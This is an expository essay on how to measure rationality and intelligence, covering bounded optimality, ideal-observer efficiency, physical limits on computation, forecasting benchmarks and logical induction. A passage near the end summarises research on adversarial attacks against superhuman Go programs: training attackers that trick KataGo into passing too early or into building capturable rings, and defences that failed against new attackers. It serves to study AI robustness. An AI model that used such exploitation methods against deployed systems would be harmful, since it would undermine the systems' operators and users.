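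The doctor who says 20% after a few seconds does so because nobody has taught her to picture 1,000 women. On Russell and Subramanian's definition, learning that method would change her program, not her machine. Her brain could run the better program, so her answer isn't the best her brain could give. Lieder and Griffiths also define a weaker standard, on which a heuristic only has to be the best choice given what evolution and experience have revealed about the person's environment. The doctor's rough guess may meet this standard if she has rarely needed such a probability, because she had little reason to learn anything better.

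Whether to treat a doctor's training as fixed depends on the purpose. A medical school deciding what to teach has to treat it as changeable, but a colleague who wants to know whether the doctor handled this morning's patient sensibly should probably treat it as fixed.

Tools raise a similar problem. If we count a calculator on her desk as part of her environment, the best program for her brain would have her pick it up. If we count it as part of her, we are assessing a different machine, with a higher best possible score.

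Bounded optimality also doesn't show which of two reasoners performs better if they have different machines. A thermostat might be bounded-optimal even if a chess grandmaster isn't. Suppose Ann needs 5 units of time for each sample and Bea needs only 1, and both draw one sample before each drive. Ann is bounded-optimal because she earns as much as her machine allows, 0.0107 points per unit of time. Bea earns 0.0145, over a third more, but she isn't bounded-optimal because this is only 81% of what she would earn with five samples.

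This result makes sense as an assessment of rationality, since Bea makes poor use of a capacity that Ann lacks. But it would be a strange way to measure intelligence. A patient choosing between two doctors, for example, would want to know how often each was right.

### Deciding how much to think

The driver could work out the table above before each drive to see how many samples to take, but that would take far longer than drawing a few more samples. She would also have to decide whether the table was worth working out, then whether that decision was worth thinking about, and so on without end. Metalevel rationality leads to this regress because it requires the best deliberation for every decision.

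Russell and Subramanian avoid it by assessing whole programs. The driver's best program might be little more than an instruction to imagine the traffic once and go. It is best because no other program would do better, and she doesn't have to know or prove this. A designer can do the difficult work before the program runs.

Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have done a designer's job for most human decisions. They contrast this with the economist George Stigler's 1961 theory of shopping, in which shoppers must work out for themselves how to balance the time they spend comparing prices against the money they save. Lieder and Griffiths's shoppers can instead follow a simple rule they already have.

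However, nobody could have a separate rule for every situation, and choosing among so many would itself take a lot of time and thought. Lieder and Griffiths conclude that people also need heuristics for choosing heuristics. They accept that these second-level heuristics won't be perfect, because learning and evolution have limits of their own. The regress of choosing how to choose stops in practice because at some level a person follows a rule without having chosen it.

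The standard is coherent but hard to use. Telling a doctor to run the best program doesn't help her decide whether to spend another minute on a case. Learning better methods also takes up some of her limited time. Lieder and Griffiths's most general definition accounts for this by scoring a mind on the expected utility of its whole life, which nobody can calculate for a real person.

We also can't assume that evolution or learning has found a good rule in every case. Both need plenty of relevant experience and mistakes that have consequences. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that this is why people can hold confused beliefs about astronomy or philosophy while making good everyday decisions. They add that spending little effort on such subjects may itself be resource-rational, which raises the suspicion that they could excuse any error this way.

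### Whether suitable costs could excuse anything

In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's paper, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that researchers are free to choose a different limit for each kind of thinking. Researchers cite a shortage of time when they study decisions, a shortage of storage when they study memory, and the number of variables a person can consider when they study reasoning. A researcher could therefore invent a limit to fit almost any result. Bates, Sims and Jacobs would allow only one kind of limit, on how much information a mental channel can carry.

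The driver should take one sample if each sample takes more than about 2.7 units of time, three if it takes between 1.3 and 2.7, and five if it takes between about 0.8 and 1.3. Every odd number of samples is best for some sampling time. A psychologist who infers the time per sample from the number of samples a driver takes will therefore find that any driver who takes an odd number is optimal.

Even so, limited time can't justify every strategy. It could never make drawing three samples and following the minority the driver's best choice, since she would do better by guessing at random. A psychologist could defend that choice as optimal only by also changing the assumptions about what she wants.

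The better remedy is to measure independently how long each sample takes. If a different experiment showed that the driver needs 1 unit of time per sample, we would know that drawing one sample earns her only 81% of what drawing five would. We could also test a prediction about new conditions. If a sample takes 5 units and a drive takes 50 instead of 10, she should switch from one sample to five. If she kept drawing one, she would not be making the best use of her time.

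Lieder and Griffiths accept this demand. They reject the idea of a single kind of limit, because a shortage of time is different from a small working memory. But they say researchers should either base their assumed limits on evidence or test them afterwards, and that a resource-rational heuristic can serve as a standard for how people ought to reason only once researchers have established those limits empirically. For example, a memory strategy designed for people who can hold seven items in mind could be disastrous for people who can hold only four.

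Researchers often lack such measurements. Vul and colleagues estimate that acting takes about ten times as long as sampling in a typical experiment, because a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a possibility may take a few tenths of a second. They call this estimate speculative. The ratio matters because the driver should draw five samples if it is ten but only one if it is two.

When researchers have to estimate from behaviour how much time and effort thinking takes, Lieder and Griffiths would judge the resulting model by how well it predicts something other than that behaviour. In one project, a computer searched for the best way to choose between bets when the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the others. It found a heuristic nobody had described, in which a person looks only at what each bet pays if the likely outcome happens and takes the first bet that pays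 enough. A later experiment confirmed that people use it for such problems.

Studies using this method have also found that people fall short. When people judge which way most of the dots in a set are moving, they gather more evidence than would maximize their earnings in the time available. In a study of planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, and matched the best strategy about 55% of the time. Both figures depend on how much weight time is assumed to have relative to decision quality, but they show that the method does not justify every behaviour.

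Lieder and Griffiths list base-rate neglect among the biases that limited attention might explain. A doctor who could attend to only one number in the mammography problem might pick the test's 80% sensitivity and ignore the 1% base rate. But she could have picked the 1% just as easily, and her answer would have been off by 7 percentage points instead of 72. Limited attention therefore excuses her error only if the test result was usually the better guide in the cases from which she learned to rely on it. We could check that by looking at those cases, without using her answer to this one.

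## The limits physics sets on any reasoner

The wider form of the feasibility standard compares the doctor with any possible physical system, including machines nobody has built. Such a system can use only the information that reaches it and perform only as many operations as its energy and matter allow. The limit on information is more useful for judging a reasoner, because in some tasks we can calculate the best performance that the information allows.

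### The ideal observer

Light reaches the eye as separate particles, called photons, and their number varies at random. The brighter of two very dim lamps will therefore sometimes send fewer photons than the other. For someone who sees only this light, the best guess is the lamp that sent more photons, which in this case is the wrong one. An *ideal observer* is a hypothetical reasoner that makes the best possible use of the information it gets. It still makes mistakes, but no other reasoner with the same information would make fewer in the long run.

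Horace Barlow, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, used this idea in the 1970s to measure human vision. In one of his tasks, people had to notice differences in the density of randomly placed dots. In a simplified version, a screen shows two patches, one from a process that produces 100 dots on average and one from a process that produces 120. The ideal observer counts the dots and picks the patch with more. It is right only about 91% of the time, because the process with the lower average sometimes produces more dots.

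Suppose a person is right 83% of the time. To compare the two, researchers convert each percentage into a sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"). For the ideal observer, this is the average difference between the patches divided by the typical size of the random variation. Then:

efficiency = (d′ of the person / d′ of the ideal observer)²

Here the two sensitivities are about 1.35 and 1.9, so the person's efficiency is about 50%. Barlow also found an efficiency of about 50% for dot density in 1978.

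The formula squares the ratio because sensitivity grows more slowly than the amount of data. With four times as many dots, the ideal observer's d′ only doubles. After squaring, efficiency is the fraction of the data the ideal observer would need to do as well as the person. *Five dichotomies in the psychophysics of ensemble perception* writes this fraction as M/N, where N is the number of items on the screen and M is the number the ideal observer would need. A person with an efficiency of 50% must have used at least half of the items, since nobody could do as well with fewer.

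This is the kind of scale Thurstone wanted for intelligence. It has a true zero, which is the score of someone who guesses, and a maximum of 1. "Twice as efficient" has a clear meaning on it, and a person's score doesn't depend on how other people do.

### How much of the information people use

Barlow also tested people on mirror symmetry, using displays in which some dots mirrored others across a line and the rest were random. In *The absolute efficiency of perceptual decisions* (1980), he reported efficiencies of up to 50% and concluded that the brain's methods for this task are not crude. People were right only 60% of the time at that efficiency, but an efficiency of 50% implies that the ideal observer would have been right only about 64% of the time.

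*Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* cites a still higher result from an experiment by Arthur Burgess, Barlow and others, in which people had to detect small increases in contrast. Efficiency reached 83%, with a standard error of 15 percentage points, when people were right 69% of the time and the ideal observer would have been right about 71% of the time.

*Posterior Probability Matching* calculates that someone who relied on a single sample, like the driver who imagines the traffic once, could be at most 44% efficient when right 69% of the time, and at most 26% efficient when right 60% of the time. The measured efficiencies were 83% and 50%, so people can evidently do better than a single sample allows when they judge what they see.

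The way we present information affects how much of it people use. Legge, Gu and Luebker (1989), in *Efficiency of graphical perception*, drew two sets of numbers from bell-shaped distributions whose means differed by one standard deviation. Two practised observers saw both sets for 0.3 or 1 second and said which came from the distribution with the higher mean. When the numbers appeared as dots at different heights, efficiency was about 60%. With ten dots in each set, that means being right about 96% of the time, compared with about 99% for the ideal observer.

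The same observers did much worse with columns of figures, and their efficiency fell almost in inverse proportion to the columns' length. We would expect this of someone who has time to read only a few figures. Someone who can take in two figures per column, for example, uses 20% of a column of ten but only 10% of a column of twenty. As Legge and colleagues point out, an observer with enough time could calculate the averages and might reach a very high efficiency. The figures contained the same information as the dots, but the observers didn't have enough time to process it.

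Poor eyesight, however, made little difference when Legge and colleagues briefly tested two people with severe visual impairments, one with an acuity of 20/1,000. They were about as efficient with the dots as people with normal sight, presumably because the dots were large and far enough apart for them to see.

A person's efficiency at one task is a poor guide to their efficiency at another. *The statistical efficiency for detecting sinusoidal modulation of average dot density* reports efficiencies of up to 50% when the dots formed a single dense bar, and lower efficiencies as the number of bars increased. In *Efficiency of stereopsis in random-dot stereograms*, Harris and Parker measured how well people use the differences between their two eyes' views to see a step in depth. Efficiency was about 20% with fewer than 30 dots, but dropped to 2% or less as the number of dots grew. People ignored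 most of the information that the extra dots added.

A reasoner's efficiency also depends on where we say the information enters it. Geisler used ideal observers to trace how much information is lost at successive stages of the eye, and the loss can be large. In a classic experiment, people in the dark could just see a flash when 54 to 148 photons reached the surface of the eye, but the light-sensitive cells absorbed only about 5 to 14 of them. A brain that made perfect use of the absorbed photons would have an efficiency of 100% if we counted from those cells, but only about 10% if we counted from the surface of the eye. The 10% figure assesses the whole person, including the losses in the eye, so the 100% figure is a fairer measure of the brain.

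With these choices made, "absolute efficiency" has a definite meaning, but we have to know the probabilities that govern the task. The experimenters knew them because they had generated the dots themselves. The probabilities are also given in the mammography problem, so an ideal observer would answer 7.8%. But nobody can state the probabilities for most questions people reason about, such as who will win an election.

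### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Computation has physical limits too. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must produce heat. Suppose a memory cell could equally well contain a 0 or a 1, and a machine resets it to 0 without checking. Two possible states have become one, which lowers the cell's entropy (roughly, a measure of how many states it could be in) by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, they do so by absorbing heat of at least:

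k × T × ln 2 = (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. At 300 kelvins (about 27°C), that would be enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second if each erasure used the minimum energy physics allows. Body temperature is slightly higher, which lowers the number of bits by about 3%.

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. A machine can in principle compute without erasing anything if each step can run backwards, as when it swaps two bits. Such a machine could give off as little heat as we like, but only by working extremely slowly.

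The physicist Seth Lloyd found a limit on computing speed in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000). In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can change from one state to a clearly different one at most 4E/h times per second, where h is Planck's constant. One kilogram of matter converted entirely into energy yields about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (E = mc²), which gives a limit of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This is a physical limit and not a design, since the computer would be at hundreds of millions of degrees.

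Estimates of how much computation the brain does vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Joseph Carlsmith concluded in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), instead estimated what it would take to simulate a brain at various levels of detail.

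| What the figure counts | Rate per second |
|---|---|
| Operations that are probably enough to match the brain's abilities (Carlsmith) | 10¹⁵ |
| Operations to simulate the brain as a network of firing neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁸ |
| Bits that 20 watts could erase at 300 K | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Operations to simulate the electrical activity of neurons in detail (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²² |
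| Operations by one kilogram of matter (Lloyd) | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

The detailed simulation needs more operations than the number of bits the brain has the energy to erase. This breaks no physical law, because the figure counts the operations of a computer imitating a brain, and the computer may need many steps to calculate what a neuron does directly.

### Why more operations don't measure intelligence

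If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, Lloyd's kilogram could do more than 10³⁵ times as many. But extra operations can add surprisingly little to intelligence, so it doesn't follow that people are 10³⁵ times less intelligent than the physical maximum.

Suppose a school has to put each of its lessons in the morning or the afternoon, and a computer tries every combination to find a timetable that meets all the requirements. With *n* lessons there are 2^*n* combinations, so each extra lesson doubles the work. A computer that checks 10¹⁵ combinations per second can handle about 50 lessons in a second, because 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵. A computer 10³⁵ times faster can handle only about 116 more, for a total of 166, because 2¹¹⁶ is about 10³⁵. A quantum computer can search 2^*n* combinations in roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps, which would raise the total to about 332, still too few for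 a school with 500 lessons.

A better method can achieve far more than faster hardware so, as with bounded optimality, how well a machine does depends heavily on its program. If every requirement concerns only two lessons (for example, French and German can't both be in the morning), each choice forces others, and a program can follow those consequences instead of trying every combination. An ordinary laptop can then handle 500 lessons in a fraction of a second.

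Faster hardware helps much more with other tasks. If doubling the size of a problem requires eight times as much work, 10³⁵ times as many operations are enough to solve a problem over 400 billion times as large. So we can't use Lloyd's limit on operations to work out how intelligent a reasoner could be unless we also know which problems it has to solve and what methods exist for solving them.

Energy efficiency is no better as a measure of intelligence. Nobody would call ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, intelligent, yet they operate much closer to Landauer's minimum than the best supercomputers do. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, cite evidence that ribosomes decode genetic instructions using less than about ten times that minimum energy.

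### Physical theories of intelligence

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two measures of what a system learns or achieves per joule of energy. The first counts the bits it learns about the structure of its environment. The second counts the bits of control that its actions give it over what it later observes. Landauer's argument implies that a system that reuses its memory can't learn more than about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule of heat at room temperature.

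Their worked example compares two language models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models predict a test text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and better predictions allow the text to be stored in fewer bits. The smaller model needs 3.44 bits per token and the larger one 2.98, which saves about 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so each extra joule saved about 0.1 bits.

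This is more than 10²¹ times below the Landauer figure, but the comparison means very little because the result depends on the length of the test text. If the text had been ten billion tokens long, the same two models would have gained 1 bit per joule. The result also depends on which energy we count. If we leave out the energy needed to prepare blank memory, a slow enough machine can copy information into it while giving off almost no heat, so its score has no upper limit. Takahashi and Hayashi accept this, call their figures "benchmark-relative rather than universal", and recommend them for comparing systems on the same test with the same accounting rules.

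Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the work a system does towards a goal per unit of information it irreversibly processes. The work includes what the system sets off elsewhere, so the measure seems to reward powerful surroundings as well as good thinking. A lock-keeper who opens a sluice to drain a canal makes one simple decision but gets credit for the energy of all the water. Fagan does subtract whatever would have happened anyway, so a person who only watches the canal drain gets nothing. Fagan describes the measure as relative to a scale and to a boundary between the system and its environment, and it also requires a goal.

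Fiderer and colleagues calculate the most energy an agent could extract from its surroundings by processing information. An agent that only receives a fixed stream of signals has to predict the stream well to extract as much as possible. But when agents' actions affect what they receive next, the best predictors are generally inefficient, and the most efficient agents have to forget some of what would help them predict. Ranking agents by the energy they extract could therefore put a worse predictor first.

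### Why no device can infer everything

A physical reasoner couldn't be right about everything even with unlimited energy. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every particle's position and all the forces acting on it, and could work out the whole past and future. David Wolpert proved in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) that no such intelligence could exist inside the universe it describes.

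Wolpert begins with the set of all possible histories of the universe. An *inference device* is anything that has a *set-up* and a *conclusion* in each history. The set-up includes the question and whatever else we fix in advance, and the conclusion is either yes or no. A computer forecasting rain and a person trying to remember whether it rained yesterday would both count. A device can infer a fact if, for every possible value of that fact, it has a set-up that makes it correctly answer whether the fact has that value. The answer must be correct in every history with that set-up.

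No device can infer its own conclusion in this sense. Suppose we ask it, "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer wasn't no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because its answer was no. Alice faced much the same problem, since her boss would promote her only if she thought the promotion unlikely.

Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot both answer every question about each other correctly. Suppose we ask one device, Ann, whether the other, Bea, will say yes, and we ask Bea whether Ann will say no. Ann is right only if they give the same answer, and Bea is right only if they give different answers, so one of them must be wrong, however clever they both are. The result assumes that we can choose the two set-ups independently, so that any question for Ann can go with any question for Bea.

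Neither proof depends on particular laws of physics. Both hold whether or not the universe is deterministic, and however much memory or computing power the devices have. But they require each device to answer yes or no. A device that could also answer "I don't know" could avoid being wrong, but it still wouldn't have inferred the fact.

The theorem rules out only a perfect record on every possible question. A device could still be right about the weather, the stars and every disease, and fail only on questions involving its own answers or those of other devices. The theorem therefore puts no useful limit on how much better than people a reasoner could be.

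### How far below the ceiling people are

A brain made of neurons seems close to some physical limits. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* explains that neurons send signals through tiny valves called ion channels, which heat can open by accident. A neuron needs many channels so that these accidents cancel out. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, become too noisy to use at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest axons probably already fire by accident about six times per second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times per second.

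Doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but makes its signals only about 40% faster. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit on what brains can do, but expects diminishing returns from building bigger or faster ones. These constraints apply to the brain's parts, and reasoning can improve without changing those parts. A doctor who learns to picture 1,000 women, for example, gets much better at diagnosis with the same neurons.

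Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?* argues that human intelligence is far below the maximum that physics allows. Our intelligence evolved over millions of years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If our ancestors had been intelligent enough for civilisation much earlier, they would have built it then, so we probably have roughly the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires. It would be a strange coincidence if that minimum were also the physical maximum.

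The conclusion is plausible, but the argument has a gap. People with anatomy much like ours lived around 300,000 years ago, so they may have been intelligent enough for farming long before they took it up. Perhaps farming only became practical once the climate was warmer and more stable. We also can't infer from the argument how far away the maximum is, or whether the distance would matter in a particular task.

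Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that people are close to the best possible performance in some important tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They consider chess, where computers far surpass us, a poor guide to most real tasks.

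Even a perfect forecaster can't avoid some error when the evidence leaves the outcome uncertain. Suppose the available evidence supports a 70% chance that a candidate will win. A perfect forecaster says 70%, and her average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Someone who says 60% has an average squared error of 0.22. Chance accounts for all of the first error and nearly all of the second, and it would take more than 300 such elections to show reliably that the first forecaster is better. But her advantage could still matter, because if a bookmaker offered odds based on 60%, she could expect to profit by betting on the candidate.

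In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported scores on ForecastBench, a test that asks people and AI models the same questions about future events. A group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had a squared error of 0.081, adjusted for question difficulty, compared with 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028. In a summer 2025 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants.

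These results are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but support it only weakly. They describe the systems of 2025, while the prediction is about what AI will ever do. Many of the ForecastBench questions, such as those about share prices and temperatures, also had little to do with geopolitics. Above all, we don't know the ideal observer's score. If it were 0.08, the superforecasters could barely improve, but if it were 0.04, they could avoid about half of their error.

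The evidence that people can be outperformed is stronger for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In that setting, the canvassers achieved at most a little over a third of what was possible, so their training and experience had not brought them close to that maximum.

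Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this isn't what they predicted. Changing your mind about a political question usually does you no harm. A donation costs money, but someone who gives to a cause they care about isn't acting against their own interests the way a fraud victim is. People may resist much harder when they have a lot to lose, and an AI's advantage might then shrink or disappear. A direct test would have to persuade people to do themselves real harm, which no ethics committee should approve.

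## Rational as far as a given critic can tell

For most questions we don't know the ideal observer's score, so we can't say how far short of it a forecaster falls. But we can find out whether anyone can predict her mistakes. If nobody can, we have no way to improve on her forecasts, though she may still be far from perfect.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article from an online encyclopaedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, calls a reasoner efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't systematically predict its mistakes. The reasoner's estimates are efficient if the observer can't tell in advance whether they will be too high or too low, so the errors in any large group of cases the observer picks beforehand should average about zero. The reasoner's choices are efficient if the observer can't think of an option that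 would serve the reasoner's own goals better.

A statistician could have predicted that Eddy's physicians would overestimate the probability of cancer, so they were not efficient relative to her. But a colleague who confused the same two probabilities, and never learned what happened to the patients, would have seen nothing wrong with their estimate of 75%. The physicians were efficient relative to him, although it was nearly ten times the correct probability.

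An efficient reasoner can also be wrong because it lacks information. Arbital compares efficient estimates to the share prices of large American companies. These prices often turn out to be wrong, but anyone who claims to know which will move by 10% in the next month is almost certainly mistaken. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a superintelligence to know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains. But we couldn't use the fact that hydrogen atoms are light to predict that its guess would be 10% too low, since it would know that fact too.

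Companies are less efficient than their share prices. When a company dismisses its chief executive, its share price often jumps immediately, which suggests that many investors already knew it was a mistake to keep him. They could not profit by correcting the mistake, so it lasted for years.

One commenter on the Arbital article objects that efficiency is enough to produce many interesting effects, but almost none of them require it. For example, a machine could make most office workers redundant while still making some mistakes that any of them could spot. Another commenter argues that a superintelligence would have to be efficient, because it would correct any bias it knew about and would be better than we are at finding its own biases. The second assumption is weak, because a reasoner can be far better than people at a task and still be worse at noticing one particular kind of mistake,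 as has happened in Go.

### Why the thresholds can change order

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* describes several levels of performance, mostly relative to people. These are the main ones, with its examples:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker than people, but capable of surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a master |
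| Par-human | Wins some games and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| Superhuman | Always beats people | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice doesn't improve it | Chess programs around 2016 |
| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Draughts programs in 2007 |

A program need not pass through these levels in order. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly is optimal but not superhuman, because people can learn to play perfectly too. A program can also be superhuman without being efficient if it wins nearly every game but sometimes makes a move that a person can see is wrong.

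The evidence that chess programs became efficient is that teams of a person and a program stopped beating programs playing alone. This is a sensible test, since a person who could reliably spot the program's mistakes would make the team stronger. But the claim appears on Arbital without a citation, along with a request for readers to supply one. According to Arbital's more cautious article on efficiency, an ordinary player should assume that a chess program's odd-looking move is a good one, but a grandmaster with hours to think might have found a better one.

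Whether an optimal player is efficient relative to everyone depends on what the player is trying to do. At noughts and crosses, a player who opens in the centre can always get at least a draw. But a corner is a better opening against an opponent who replies at random, because seven of the eight possible replies to it lose against good play, compared with four of the eight replies to the centre. An observer who knew that the opponent played this way could therefore improve on a player who opens in the centre, even if that player never makes a losing move.

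### Draughts, Go and a weak player that beats a strong one

Schaeffer proved that optimal play by both sides in draughts leads to a draw. His proof gives each side a way to get at least that result, so nobody will ever find a strategy that beats a program following it. The proof doesn't give the right move for all of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but the program needs moves only for positions that can arise when it follows the proof.

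Nobody has a proof of this kind for Go on a full-sized board, so players have had to guess how far they are from perfect play. They express the distance in handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. Arbital quotes an unattributed remark that Go masters had estimated that they were one or two stones below perfect play, and changed this to three or four after facing AlphaGo. Losing to AlphaGo showed that the gap was at least as large as AlphaGo's lead over them, but not how much larger, because nobody knew how far AlphaGo was from perfect play.

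A few years later, researchers found that Go programs stronger than any person had a weakness that an amateur could understand. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but this one played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It therefore learned to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well.

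The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search, and a simple rule about passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the corrected program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

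The second attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games. Elo ratings would misrepresent these players, because human amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs.

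People can use the strategy without a computer's help. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won a game after giving the program nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. If we measured strength by handicaps, this game would put him at least nine stones above a program that plays better than any human champion.

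KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind, and KataGo then nearly always beat the original attacker. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against the new version.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

1. *Training on examples.* KataGo had trained on many more ring positions by May 2024. A newly trained attacker won 56% of games against that version, although KataGo searched over 65,000 positions per move.
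2. *Repeated rounds of attack and defence.* After nine rounds, the program could beat all the attackers it had trained against. The next attacker won 42% of games at the same level of search. Another attacker, trained separately, won 81% when the program searched only 512 positions per move, but 4% when it searched about 4,000.
3. *A different kind of neural network.* Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old type was the cause. The new program lost 78% of games to an attacker, again with over 65,000 positions per move.

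Defending a program against a known attacker was easy, but every defended program lost to a new attacker, usually one that used another version of the ring. Tseng and colleagues say that people find all these versions about equally easy to handle. They call a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a losing blunder that a person would avoid, and none of the three programs met this standard. The results cover only how these programs played up to 2024, so they don't prove that a robust Go program is impossible.

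Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. So KataGo might well have looked efficient relative to its users. That changed once the users saw the attacker's games, even though the program was the same.

### Regret

A mathematician can specify the critics in advance instead of waiting for one to turn up. One way is to compare a learner with a fixed set of simple predictors. After a number of rounds:

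regret = the learner's mistakes − the mistakes of the best predictor in the class

Suppose the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for 1,000 rounds, and a learner guesses wrong 500 times. The comparison class contains two predictors, "always 0" and "always 1", which are also wrong 500 times each, so the learner's regret is zero. If we add a third predictor, "alternate, starting with 0", which makes no mistakes, the learner's regret rises to 500, even though its guesses haven't changed. A learner that noticed the pattern after two mistakes would have a regret of −498 against the first class and 2 against the second.

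A learner can compete with a large class of predictors without making many mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 predictors and one of them is always right, but the learner doesn't know which. It can follow the majority of those that have not yet made a mistake. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the remaining predictors were wrong too, so it drops them. It can therefore make at most nine mistakes, however long the sequence is. With a million predictors, the limit is 19. But Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no computable learner can compete in this way with every computable predictor.

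Low regret can also be a poor goal if the rewards depend on what someone expects the learner to do. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe a choice between a safe option, which gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one. The risky option gives 1 if a copy of the agent's program would take the safe option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes the safe option gets 0.5 per round but also has a regret of 0.5 per round, because the risky option would always have given 1.

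If the agent instead takes each option half the time, it earns only 0.25 per round, because the risky option never pays when the agent takes it. The safe option would have paid 0.5 every time, and the risky option would have paid 1 in half the rounds, which also averages 0.5. The agent's regret is therefore 0.25, so both its regret and its earnings are half what they were before. Regret is misleading here because we calculate it by changing the agent's choice while leaving the copy's choice the same.

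### Logical induction

Critics can also bet against a reasoner. In a Dutch book, the bookmaker can use any bets he can construct, however much computation it takes to find them. The theory of *logical induction* allows only bets that a reasonably fast program could find.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's credences as prices. Each day, the reasoner sets prices for shares in mathematical statements, and a share is worth $1 if its statement is true. Traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell at these prices while a slow but reliable process publishes proofs. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if, given what has been proved so far, the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. A trader is polynomial-time if the number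 of steps it needs on day *n* never exceeds some fixed polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³ + 10.

Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day risks about $5 before the proof. After that, she makes a guaranteed profit of 50 cents a day forever, so she exploits the reasoner.

Traders can profit even from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a proof shows that at least one of two statements is true, but neither statement can be proved on its own. If the reasoner sells shares in one for 20 cents and in the other for 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5, and together they must be worth at least $10. If the reasoner never corrects these prices, the trader can repeat the trade without limit.

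A reasoner that meets the criterion doesn't have to be logically omniscient. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if remote digits of π look random to any program as fast as the reasoner, its credence that such a digit is a 7 will approach 10%, although coherence would require a credence of 0% or 100%. Its credences also approach coherence as the number of days goes to infinity.

They also describe an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which this trader has nothing to gain by trading. A sentence like the one about Alice's promotion, which is true only if its own price is below 50 cents, could make such prices impossible to find, because a trader who bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other would trade at every price. The theory therefore requires traders to change their orders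 gradually as prices change, so that somewhere between buying and selling there is a price at which they do neither.

*Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* shows that any prices meeting the criterion could have come from a market in which all the polynomial-time traders took part. The reasoner's prices are efficient relative to these traders, much as share prices are efficient relative to investors.

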